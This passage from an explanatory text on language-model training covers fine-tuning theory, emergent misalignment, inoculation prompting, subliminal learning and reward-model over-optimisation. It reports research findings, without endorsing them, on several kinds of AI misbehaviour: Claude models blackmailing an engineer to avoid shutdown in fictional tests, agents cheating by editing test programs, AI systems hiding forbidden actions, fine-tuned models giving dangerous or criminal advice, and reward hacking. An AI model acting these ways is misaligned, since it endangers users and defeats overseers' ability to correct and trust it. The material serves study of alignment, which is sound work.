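- It must use the same parameters for every token, as language models do. With separate parameters for each step, ln M would grow with the length.
- The total reward must have a fixed maximum, as when a grader gives one mark for the whole answer. If every step can earn a point, R grows with the length, and the bound grows in proportion.
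- The demonstrator must always respond in the same way. Otherwise the shortfall shrinks with the square root of n instead of with n.

Foster and colleagues also show that, under the first condition, consulting the expert during training, as DAgger does, cannot improve on these guarantees in general. In their experiments, longer episodes did not make imitation noticeably worse for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. Imitation did get worse with length on a simple language task, closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the task, since longer bracket sequences need a more complex model.

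Language models are least likely to meet the first condition, because a model of limited size cannot exactly represent everyone who writes on the internet, or a much stronger model it is trained to copy. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when this condition fails, next-token training can return a model whose error exceeds the lowest achievable error by a factor that grows in proportion to the length of the sequence.

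*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this happens even though the model never has to continue text it wrote that differs from the training data. Each answer has 100 tokens, and each token is 0 or 1. For 99% of prompts, the demonstrator picks every token at random. For the other 1%, every token is 1. The model has a single parameter, between 0 and 1, that affects its answers to both kinds of prompt.

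At 0, the model handles the common prompts perfectly and fails on the rare ones. But the loss is lowest at 1, where each token in a common answer has a 52.5% chance of being 1 and each token in a rare answer has a 73% chance. Moving from 0 to 1 raises the common prompts' contribution to the average loss by 0.12 and lowers the rare prompts' contribution by 0.38, because 100 badly predicted tokens add up to a very large loss. The model now gets common answers slightly wrong, and its chance of writing 100 ones in a row is still practically zero.

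Jiang and colleagues also found a better method for simple models of this kind. Its worst-case factor grows only with the square root of the length. Assuming a standard conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly, they proved that no efficient method can improve on this if it has to return a model of the same kind.

Fewer studies have measured the effect in trained systems than have proved theorems about it. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) compared sequences of stock market messages generated by a model with the real continuations. The divergence between them was 3.1 times as large in the last 25 messages as in the first 25.

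For language models, a stronger model can act as the expert in a method like DAgger. In *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026), a student model reasons until it makes a mistake, and a teacher model writes the correct steps from just before that point. The training text keeps the student's mistake, adds a word such as "However", and continues with the teacher's correction. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried the easier method of inserting artificial mistakes into correct reasoning, but saw no significant improvement even on simple tasks. The models often noticed their own mistakes and then repeated them. The researchers attributed much of the failure to the difference between the inserted mistakes and the ones the models made themselves.

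### What demonstrations add to pretraining

A pretrained model has learned to continue web pages, so it may follow a question with more questions. Training on demonstrations teaches it to answer instead. In 2022 OpenAI used demonstrations in the first of three stages that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, some submitted by customers and others written by the contractors. The other two stages used human comparisons to train the model with rewards.

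The choice of prompts affected how well the model performed. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of academic language tasks, and these models did slightly worse on customers' requests than the one trained on the contractors' demonstrations. About 46% of the customers' requests asked the model to write something, and only 3.5% asked it to classify something. The researchers acknowledge that their training fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and themselves.

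A year later, Zhou and colleagues used far fewer demonstrations, fine-tuning a model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from online forums and how-to guides and wrote most of the rest themselves. Human evaluators judged the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of 300 test prompts. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

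From this, the researchers proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format and style to use. Their results support a weaker claim, that fine-tuning on a few good examples can be very effective. GPT-4 still won most comparisons with their model. With only 13 safety demonstrations, their model gave unsafe responses to four of ten prompts with malicious intent.

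Critics objected that accuracy on many tasks keeps rising with more fine-tuning, which should not happen if the pretrained model already has the ability. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that the dispute persisted because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". They propose measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. The program can use the pretrained model, which does not count toward its length, and might contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights.

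The three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much as a short paragraph of text, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. A program about the size of a digital photograph raised it to 78.4%, and much larger programs hardly helped further. The smallest model's score kept rising until the program reached about 6 gigabytes. Both sides are therefore partly right, since most of the improvement needs very little information but the last few percentage points can need a great deal. These lengths are only upper limits, because no one can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

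A small amount of information can still make a large difference to behaviour. One bit is enough to switch a model between answering and refusing, if it can already do both. Fine-tuning can also change the model's internals. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared a small model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning on four tasks. Their similarity stayed at 0.96 or above, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. When Chopra broke the activations down into separate features, the similarity fell as low as 0.56 in a late layer, and some of the features that changed were unrelated to the task. Part of that drop may come from the tool used to separate the features, which had been fitted to the model before fine-tuning.

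### Facts the model does not know

If fine-tuning mainly brings out what a model learned in pretraining, demonstrations of unfamiliar facts should be a problem. Suppose a demonstration gives the birthday of someone who never appeared in the pretraining text. Before fine-tuning, the model has a 90% chance of outputting "I don't know" and a 10% chance of outputting a date, with all 365 dates equally likely. Its loss on the demonstration is −ln(0.1/365), or 8.2.

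Memorising the date would remove 5.9 of this loss. The remaining 2.3 comes from the low probability the model gives to naming any date, and training can remove that part by raising the probability. The increase can carry over to people whose birthdays the model has not learned, so even a correct demonstration can teach it to make up birthdays. This adds to the pressure to guess that comes from grading by accuracy.

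*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that supervised fine-tuning changes how confidently a model responds more than where it stores facts, and that forcing new knowledge into the model at this stage makes hallucinations worse. People who write demonstrations can't easily avoid introducing new facts, because they don't know which ones the model has learned. Demonstrations that the model writes itself, like the mathematics solutions in the work of RRV and colleagues, are less likely to contain facts it has never seen.

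### Demonstrations in current training

The number of demonstrations has grown greatly since LIMA, and in some projects people no longer write most of them. *IQuest-Q1* (IQuest Research, 2026) describes the training of an open-weight model that writes software and operates computers through typed commands. The model's SFT used more than 290 billion tokens in two stages, nearly 400,000 times as many as in LIMA's 1,000 examples. This was still only about 1% of the 29 trillion tokens in the model's earlier training.

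Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes after pretraining and "mid-training", which uses a mix of high-quality text, questions with answers, and records of AI agents at work. Reinforcement learning follows SFT. In this project, SFT is meant to teach the model basic skills that the later stages can build on.

Many training examples are records of agents carrying out tasks that other programs generated, often from public code repositories. Each record contains the user's instructions, the agent's messages and commands, and the output of the tools it used. The loss covers only the agent's messages and commands, so the model reads the instructions and tool output but is not trained to produce them.

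An agent can complete a task by cheating, for example by finding a leaked solution or editing the test program, and SFT on the record of that work would teach the model to do the same. IQuest Research removes leaked solutions beforehand and blocks forbidden actions while the agent works. It then checks the finished records with fixed rules and language models, and excludes confirmed cases of cheating from the training data.

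A later stage, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, addresses the gap between the demonstrator's text and the model's own. "On-policy" means that the model trains on its own current outputs. One of four expert models, chosen by task type, scores each token in those outputs by how much higher or lower a probability it assigns to that token than the model did. As in DAgger, the learner gets feedback on situations it reached by itself, but here the feedback is a score for what it wrote rather than the right answer.

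A language model can copy accidental features of its demonstrations. In one long task, IQuest-Q1 made 35 errors by using the wrong names and settings for unfamiliar tools. An agent built on the same model traced the errors to the training data. Most of the data described tools in a single format, and some of it contained commands that didn't match the tools' definitions. Human experts then approved another training run with the faulty records cleaned up and a wider range of formats.

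## What a model learns beyond the task its examples show

IQuest-Q1 copied faulty tool commands and then made mistakes with tools. Demonstrations can also change what a model does on subjects they never mention. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text by many kinds of author, and knowing the kind of author often helps predict what comes next. Someone who writes a health page telling readers never to see a doctor probably gives bad advice on vaccines too. To predict such text well, a model has to work out what sort of person wrote it, and fine-tuning on a set of answers can change what sort of author the model writes like.

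### Insecure code and broad misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes their dataset as 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contain security flaws. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the trained models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. In goal misgeneralisation the training feedback is correct, but here the examples are bad, and the puzzle is why they change the models' behaviour so far beyond code.

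To measure emergent misalignment, researchers have a second language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley and colleagues found 20% of answers misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on a wider set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code also lowered the alignment scores of GPT-4.1 and two newer, much larger Qwen models.

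Wang and colleagues at OpenAI showed that training data other than code can also cause misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and every dataset caused more misalignment than the insecure code did. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

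### The same code in a different context

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. The first contained secure code and did not cause broad misalignment. The second contained the same kind of vulnerable code, but the users requested it for teaching, such as for a computer security course. This change removed most of the broad misalignment.

The second control matters because the two datasets teach the model different things, even though it learns to write nearly the same tokens in both cases. The prompts can explain the difference. The loss in supervised fine-tuning depends on the probability of each token given the prompt, and the prompt affects what an answer implies about its author.

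Suppose a reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that an assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant would answer an ordinary request with vulnerable code 90% of the time, and a well-meaning one would do so 10% of the time, by accident. Each vulnerable answer multiplies the odds of malice by 9, so four of them raise the probability of malice from 0.1% to 87%. If the user asks for vulnerable code to use in a class, both kinds of assistant would provide it, so the answer doesn't change the odds.

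Gradient descent does not carry out this calculation, but a model that writes more like a malicious author gives unrequested flaws a higher probability. This lowers the loss on the first dataset and does little to lower it on the second.

Other harmless controls have mostly given the same result. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared 104 fine-tuned models with counterparts trained on harmless answers. The harmless training lowered the average misalignment score by 0.023, and the models given harmful training scored 0.229 higher on average than their harmless counterparts. The one clear exception was a 14-billion-parameter model whose score rose by 0.275 after training on secure code.

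The contrast between insecure and educational code is less reliable in small models. Nadaf trained versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on each dataset and examined the first training step. The insecure code moved the model further towards misaligned answers to unrelated questions, as the account based on authorship predicts, but the difference was only about 7% of the movement the two datasets shared. After 375 steps, the versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on educational code did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

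### Evidence that the model adopts a persona

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into separate features, to look for the change inside GPT-4o. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning and found the ten with the strongest influence on misalignment. The most influential, which they named "toxic persona", is most active on text such as quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the others respond to sarcasm and satire.

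Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model many personas, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers would then strengthen the bad personas, because they make those answers more probable, and the model would also show the personas' other behaviour.

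Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 62% in previously aligned models. The researchers searched a million web documents for the features' likely origins and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

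The loss of safety training during fine-tuning cannot be the whole cause of the broader misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers. A reward contains far less information than a written answer, which suggests that the model needed little new information to develop the broader behaviour. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes referred to itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

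Nadaf also considers whether broad misalignment is a by-product of training. The weights that help with the narrow task may happen to affect unrelated behaviour too, without any idea of an author connecting the two. To test this, he had the model read identical answers twice before any harmful training, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in internal activity depended only on who was supposed to be speaking. This difference was similar across four unrelated subjects, including code.

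Blocking this part of the model's activity during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random part of the same size changed nothing. Adding it to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. But the block also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so the experiment does not cleanly separate that behaviour from the broader misalignment. Nadaf also found that a fixed amount of bad data caused more misalignment when it covered four subjects instead of one. This fits the idea that the model treats its examples as evidence about their author, because bad advice in four fields is stronger evidence of a person's character than bad advice in one. All the results come from a single model.

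Training on harmless examples can also make a model misaligned. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. It became somewhat misaligned, but a version trained to express popular tastes did not. The researchers propose that the model treats unpopular tastes as a sign of bad intent. Their evidence is indirect and comes from a method of preventing the effect.

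### Naming the unwanted trait during training

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training prompts before fine-tuning, telling the model to show the trait they do not want it to learn. They leave the answers unchanged and remove the instruction when they use the model.

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. In a second test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and a model trained without the instruction used Spanish about 60% of the time. When the instruction was added only to the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

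The slope of cross-entropy, p − y, shows how this could work. Suppose the demonstration is in Spanish, but the model has only a 1% chance of starting its answer in Spanish. The slope for choosing Spanish is 0.01 − 1 = −0.99, a strong push towards it. If the instruction raises the probability to 95%, the slope is only −0.05, so the model learns little about Spanish. The instruction does not make capitals more probable, so the model still learns those.

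The same formula suggests that an instruction can be too strong. If only 60% of the training answers are in Spanish, the average slope is 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35, and training pushes the model away from Spanish. A parallel paper by Wichers and colleagues from the same month, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports cases in which a prompt brought out more of a trait than the examples contained and training reduced the trait. In a more successful test, the examples were both playful and short. Training with a prompt that asked for short answers made the model nearly as playful as ordinary training did, but with almost none of the brevity.

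To reduce emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It almost eliminated the broad misalignment caused by training on three datasets, which contained insecure code, cheating on tasks and unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. An instruction that described the code's hidden errors also worked, but a similar one that left out the errors did not. If malice in the prompt already accounts for the answers, training pushes the model less towards malice in general. The teaching context in the experiment by Betley and colleagues seems to work the same way.

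Tan and colleagues tested the role of meaning by first teaching a small model that Bob speaks Spanish and Alice writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked nearly as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" worked less well for capitals, and the researchers do not know why. They also found that inoculated models occasionally gave misaligned answers, and that some later prompts, including one telling the model to write secure code, brought the misalignment back.

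### Misalignment that depends on a cue

Dubiński and colleagues found that several remedies for emergent misalignment leave a model that behaves well on standard tests but badly when a question resembles its training data.

One remedy is to mix the harmful examples with ordinary ones. The researchers fine-tuned two models on insecure code mixed with helpful replies to general requests. They then asked the eight standard questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python text. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

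| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The instruction about format is harmless, and a developer who tested only plain questions would have seen almost nothing wrong. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poisonous ingredients. When 20% of the recipes were harmful, it gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. More generally, the effect of harmful examples depends on the rest of the dataset, as *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) also shows.

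Training on good examples afterwards can also leave misalignment that standard tests miss. Wang and colleagues reported that about 120 examples of secure code reduced a misaligned GPT-4o's misalignment score to 0.1% on their test, and that a similar number of correct health answers reduced it to 0.5%. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Their models then passed the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers to prompts with cues from the insecure code.

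GPT-4.1 trained on the educational control dataset was also significantly misaligned when the test questions mentioned an educational purpose. After inoculation prompting, the inoculation prompt itself could bring out misalignment, as could harmless prompts of a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. Training the model on answers it had written itself, or on answers that included reasoning, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

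These results show that a model can learn one persona for most conversations and another for those that resemble a particular part of its training data, rather than a single bad persona for all of them. The remedies still have some value, since they often eliminate misalignment when the cue is absent and reduce it when the cue is present. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used inoculation prompting when training production models with reinforcement learning.

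### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In all these experiments, a person reading the training data could notice something odd, even if it was only an unusual taste in music. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that traits can also pass from one model to another through data in which a reader would notice nothing odd.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the method Cloud and colleagues used. They prompt a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a "student" model only on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats, with the teacher's enthusiasm. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and found it reliably in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and a small Qwen model.

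They did not find the effect when the teacher and the student came from different base models. This suggests that the numbers don't contain a hidden message about cats that any reader could decode. A toy model with two weights shows how a shared starting point could matter. Its score for a certain number is the sum of the weights, and its score for "cat" is the first weight plus twice the second. Both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to like cats moves both to 1, which also raises its number score to 2.

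The student starts from the same weights and trains only to match the number score. The first step raises both weights equally, for example to 0.2 each, which raises its score for "cat" from 0 to 0.6. In a different model, where the score for "cat" is the first weight minus the second, the same step on the same numbers would leave that score at 0.

Treating the examples as evidence about their author therefore explains less here than it does for insecure code, where the content of the answers matters. The data contains no mentions of cats, so filtering them out would not help. Tan and colleagues saw early signs that inoculation prompting can reduce the transfer.

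Researchers disagree about how widely the effect occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. The paper tests open-weight models because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

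Good examples might improve a model's behaviour on subjects they do not cover, just as bad ones can worsen it. Researchers at Anthropic tried this after some Claude models behaved badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. On their account, the model treated the prompt in an unfamiliar situation as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in fiction might. In one of the tests, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

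The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with good behaviour | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
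| The same, with more data | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The assistant resisted temptation in all of the second row's roughly 10,000 examples, but the model trained on them improved only slightly. For the third row, the researchers told Claude to think carefully about its ethical obligations when answering, then deleted that instruction before training. The assistant behaved equally well in both sets, but the third row's answers gave more of the reasons for its behaviour.

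The advice data differed most from the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it. Yet 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of cases like the test. This result depended on the quality of the answers. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

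The advice also improved results on a separate automated assessment of many other kinds of misbehaviour, whereas training on cases like the test did not. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training data. Training on cases like the test can therefore leave a problem in place while making the test unable to detect it.

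A third approach used documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well, both of which resembled pretraining text rather than demonstrations. The stories did not target the scenarios in the test. With a large, well-made set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Documents also taught the contents of the constitution better than the same material in question-and-answer form. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that new facts in an assistant's answers may teach the model that the assistant makes things up. This resembles the problem with demonstrations of unfamiliar birthdays.

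Even after this training, a model answered differently when researchers asked what it believed than when they asked what Claude believes, so it had not fully taken on the character in the documents.

Seven months later, Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a less encouraging account. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned cases in which Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

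The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalisation when they trained on cases like the test, and their successes show only that some data can do better. They ran their experiments mainly on small and medium-sized Claude models and do not fully understand why the documents work. They say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests do not cover.

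## How labels become rewards

Reinforcement learning adjusts a language model according to scores for its own outputs, and those scores usually depend on labelled data of another kind. The label may be a record of which of two answers a person preferred, the final answer to a problem, or a set of tests that a program has to pass.

### Why people compare answers

A demonstration has to come from someone who can do the task. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train systems on tasks people can recognise but not perform, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. They repeatedly showed a person two clips of the robot's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another.

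Researchers asked people for comparisons instead of marks out of ten because people's comparisons were much more consistent. The same holds for text. Few people can write a good poem on request, but most can say which of two they prefer. Unlike a demonstration, a comparison also includes an answer to avoid.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons, one for each pair.

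### Training the reward model

People cannot score every output during reinforcement learning, because the system produces far too many. In 2017, researchers trained a second model to predict people's choices and used it to score the outputs, which cut the human feedback needed by a factor of roughly 1,000. This second model, called the reward model, is trained by ordinary supervised learning. Each input is a pair of answers, and the label is the one that a person preferred.

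The reward model gives each answer a score, r. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, turns two scores into a predicted preference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the same formula that turned the hospital's score into a probability of pneumonia, applied here to the difference between two scores. The loss is again cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual choice. If A scores 1 point more than B, the predicted preference for A is 73%. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person chose A, and 1.31 if the person chose B. When the person chose A, the slope of the loss is 0.73 − 1 = −0.27 with respect to A's score and +0.27 with respect to B's, so training raises A's score and lowers B's.

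A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between answers' scores. Adding 10 points to every score would not change any prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted their reward model's scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

A reward model has an error rate like any other classifier. In the InstructGPT project, the contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models matched the choices of the contractors whose labels they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. That looks like human performance, but it may not be the ceiling. If 84% of people would make the same choice on every pair, two random people would agree 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%, of the time, yet a model that always picked the majority's choice would be right 84% of the time.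 If instead some pairs are obvious and the rest are coin tosses, no model can do better than about 73%. The agreement rate alone does not show which is closer to the truth. (Some labels in such datasets are also plainly wrong, as the audit of HH-RLHF found.)

### Training the language model against it

Reinforcement learning then starts from the model that has already learned from demonstrations, and repeats four steps:

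1. The language model writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The reward model scores the answer.
3. The training program subtracts a penalty if the language model has drifted from its starting point.
4. The program adjusts the parameters to make answers with above-average results more probable.

With the penalty, the quantity to maximise is

r − β × ln(current probability of the answer / its probability at the start).

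β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose an answer scores 2, β is 0.1, and the current model is ten times as likely as the original to write that answer. The penalty is 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23, which leaves a reward of 1.77. The average logarithm of this likelihood ratio over the current model's answers is the KL divergence between the two models. The reward model was trained on answers from models close to the original, so there is less reason to trust its scores as the current model drifts further.

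This stage needs prompts but no new human labels. For InstructGPT, it used about 31,000 prompts. Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. That result reflects the demonstrations as well as the rewards. Scores on several public language tests fell, but Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

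### How optimisation finds the reward model's mistakes

A classifier labels whatever inputs it is given, but a reward model scores outputs from a system that is learning to raise those scores. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an impressive but invented quotation, and the reward model ranks these answers above all others even though they are the worst. It ranks every other pair correctly. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include one of these answers, so the reward model is about 99.8% accurate.

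The simplest way to use the reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The chance of picking an answer with an invented quotation is 1.6% with 16 answers and 63% with 1,000. The reward model is no less accurate with 1,000 answers, but the answer it picks is more likely to be one it scored too highly.

Reinforcement learning has the same effect, and the penalty only limits it. The policy that best balances reward against drift multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose answers with invented quotations score 1 point more than all the others, which have equal scores. With β at 0.5, their share rises from 0.1% to 0.7%. With β at 0.1, it rises to 96%.

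Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking when the system scores well while doing badly at the intended task. The models that gave nonsense answers with zero confidence were an example, though the fault there was in a formula, not a learned reward. In an early example from the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, and an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. Collecting new comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed made such failures less likely.

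Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because asking people at every stage would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised language models against those smaller models. The score from the smaller model kept rising, while the "gold" score from the large one rose at first and then fell.

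The gold score followed a simple curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model, then

- for best-of-n sampling, gold score = d(a − b × d)
- for reinforcement learning, gold score = d(a − b × ln d).

If a is 1 and b is 0.2, for example, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest gold score, 1.25, at a distance of 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peak gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The drift penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Its effect was like that of stopping training early, although the researchers warned that this could depend on their settings.

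Random noise in the scores cannot explain the fall in true reward. If true quality and the reward model's error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, the true reward should keep rising, half as fast as the score. Gao and colleagues concluded that the fall had another cause, such as errors that grow as the answers become less like those the reward model was trained on.

Adding more labels brings diminishing returns. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that formula alone, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by about 40%, and doubling from 300,000 to 600,000 adds less than 3%. For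 the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The study used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of existing answers rather than reinforcement learning, and its judge was a model, not a person.

### Whether accurate reward models train better models

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of comparisons, but by 2024 there were signs that this accuracy was a poor guide. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark, tended to produce worse language models when used for training.

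Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offered an explanation. Accuracy depends only on how the reward model orders answers, but learning also depends on the gaps between their rewards. In the simplest case, where each possible answer has its own adjustable score in the language model, the push on that score is the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. If two equally likely answers have rewards of 1 and 0, the push on the better one is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the rewards are 0.51 and 0.50, the order is the same but the push is 0.0025. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 would fix this example, but it would not help much if the reward model gave nearly equal rewards to common answers and widely different rewards only to rare ones.

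They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, again with another model as the source of true reward. One reward model ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave the language model's usual answers very similar scores, and it trained the language model more slowly than others that ranked at most 66% of such pairs correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the rewards and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. The negative sign means little, since the researchers built one of the six to be accurate and slow. Variance and accuracy combined predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

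Accuracy still mattered in longer runs, where the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell with the imperfect reward models. Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model for one language model was often not the best for another.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger comparison, using a harder benchmark in which the reward model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling. The researchers then used 17 of the reward models for reinforcement learning. Low scores predicted poor results, but reward models that scored between about 50 and 68 trained almost equally good language models, as long as they suited the model they were training. Some of the highest scorers did badly because they were built on a different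 model from the one in training, or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

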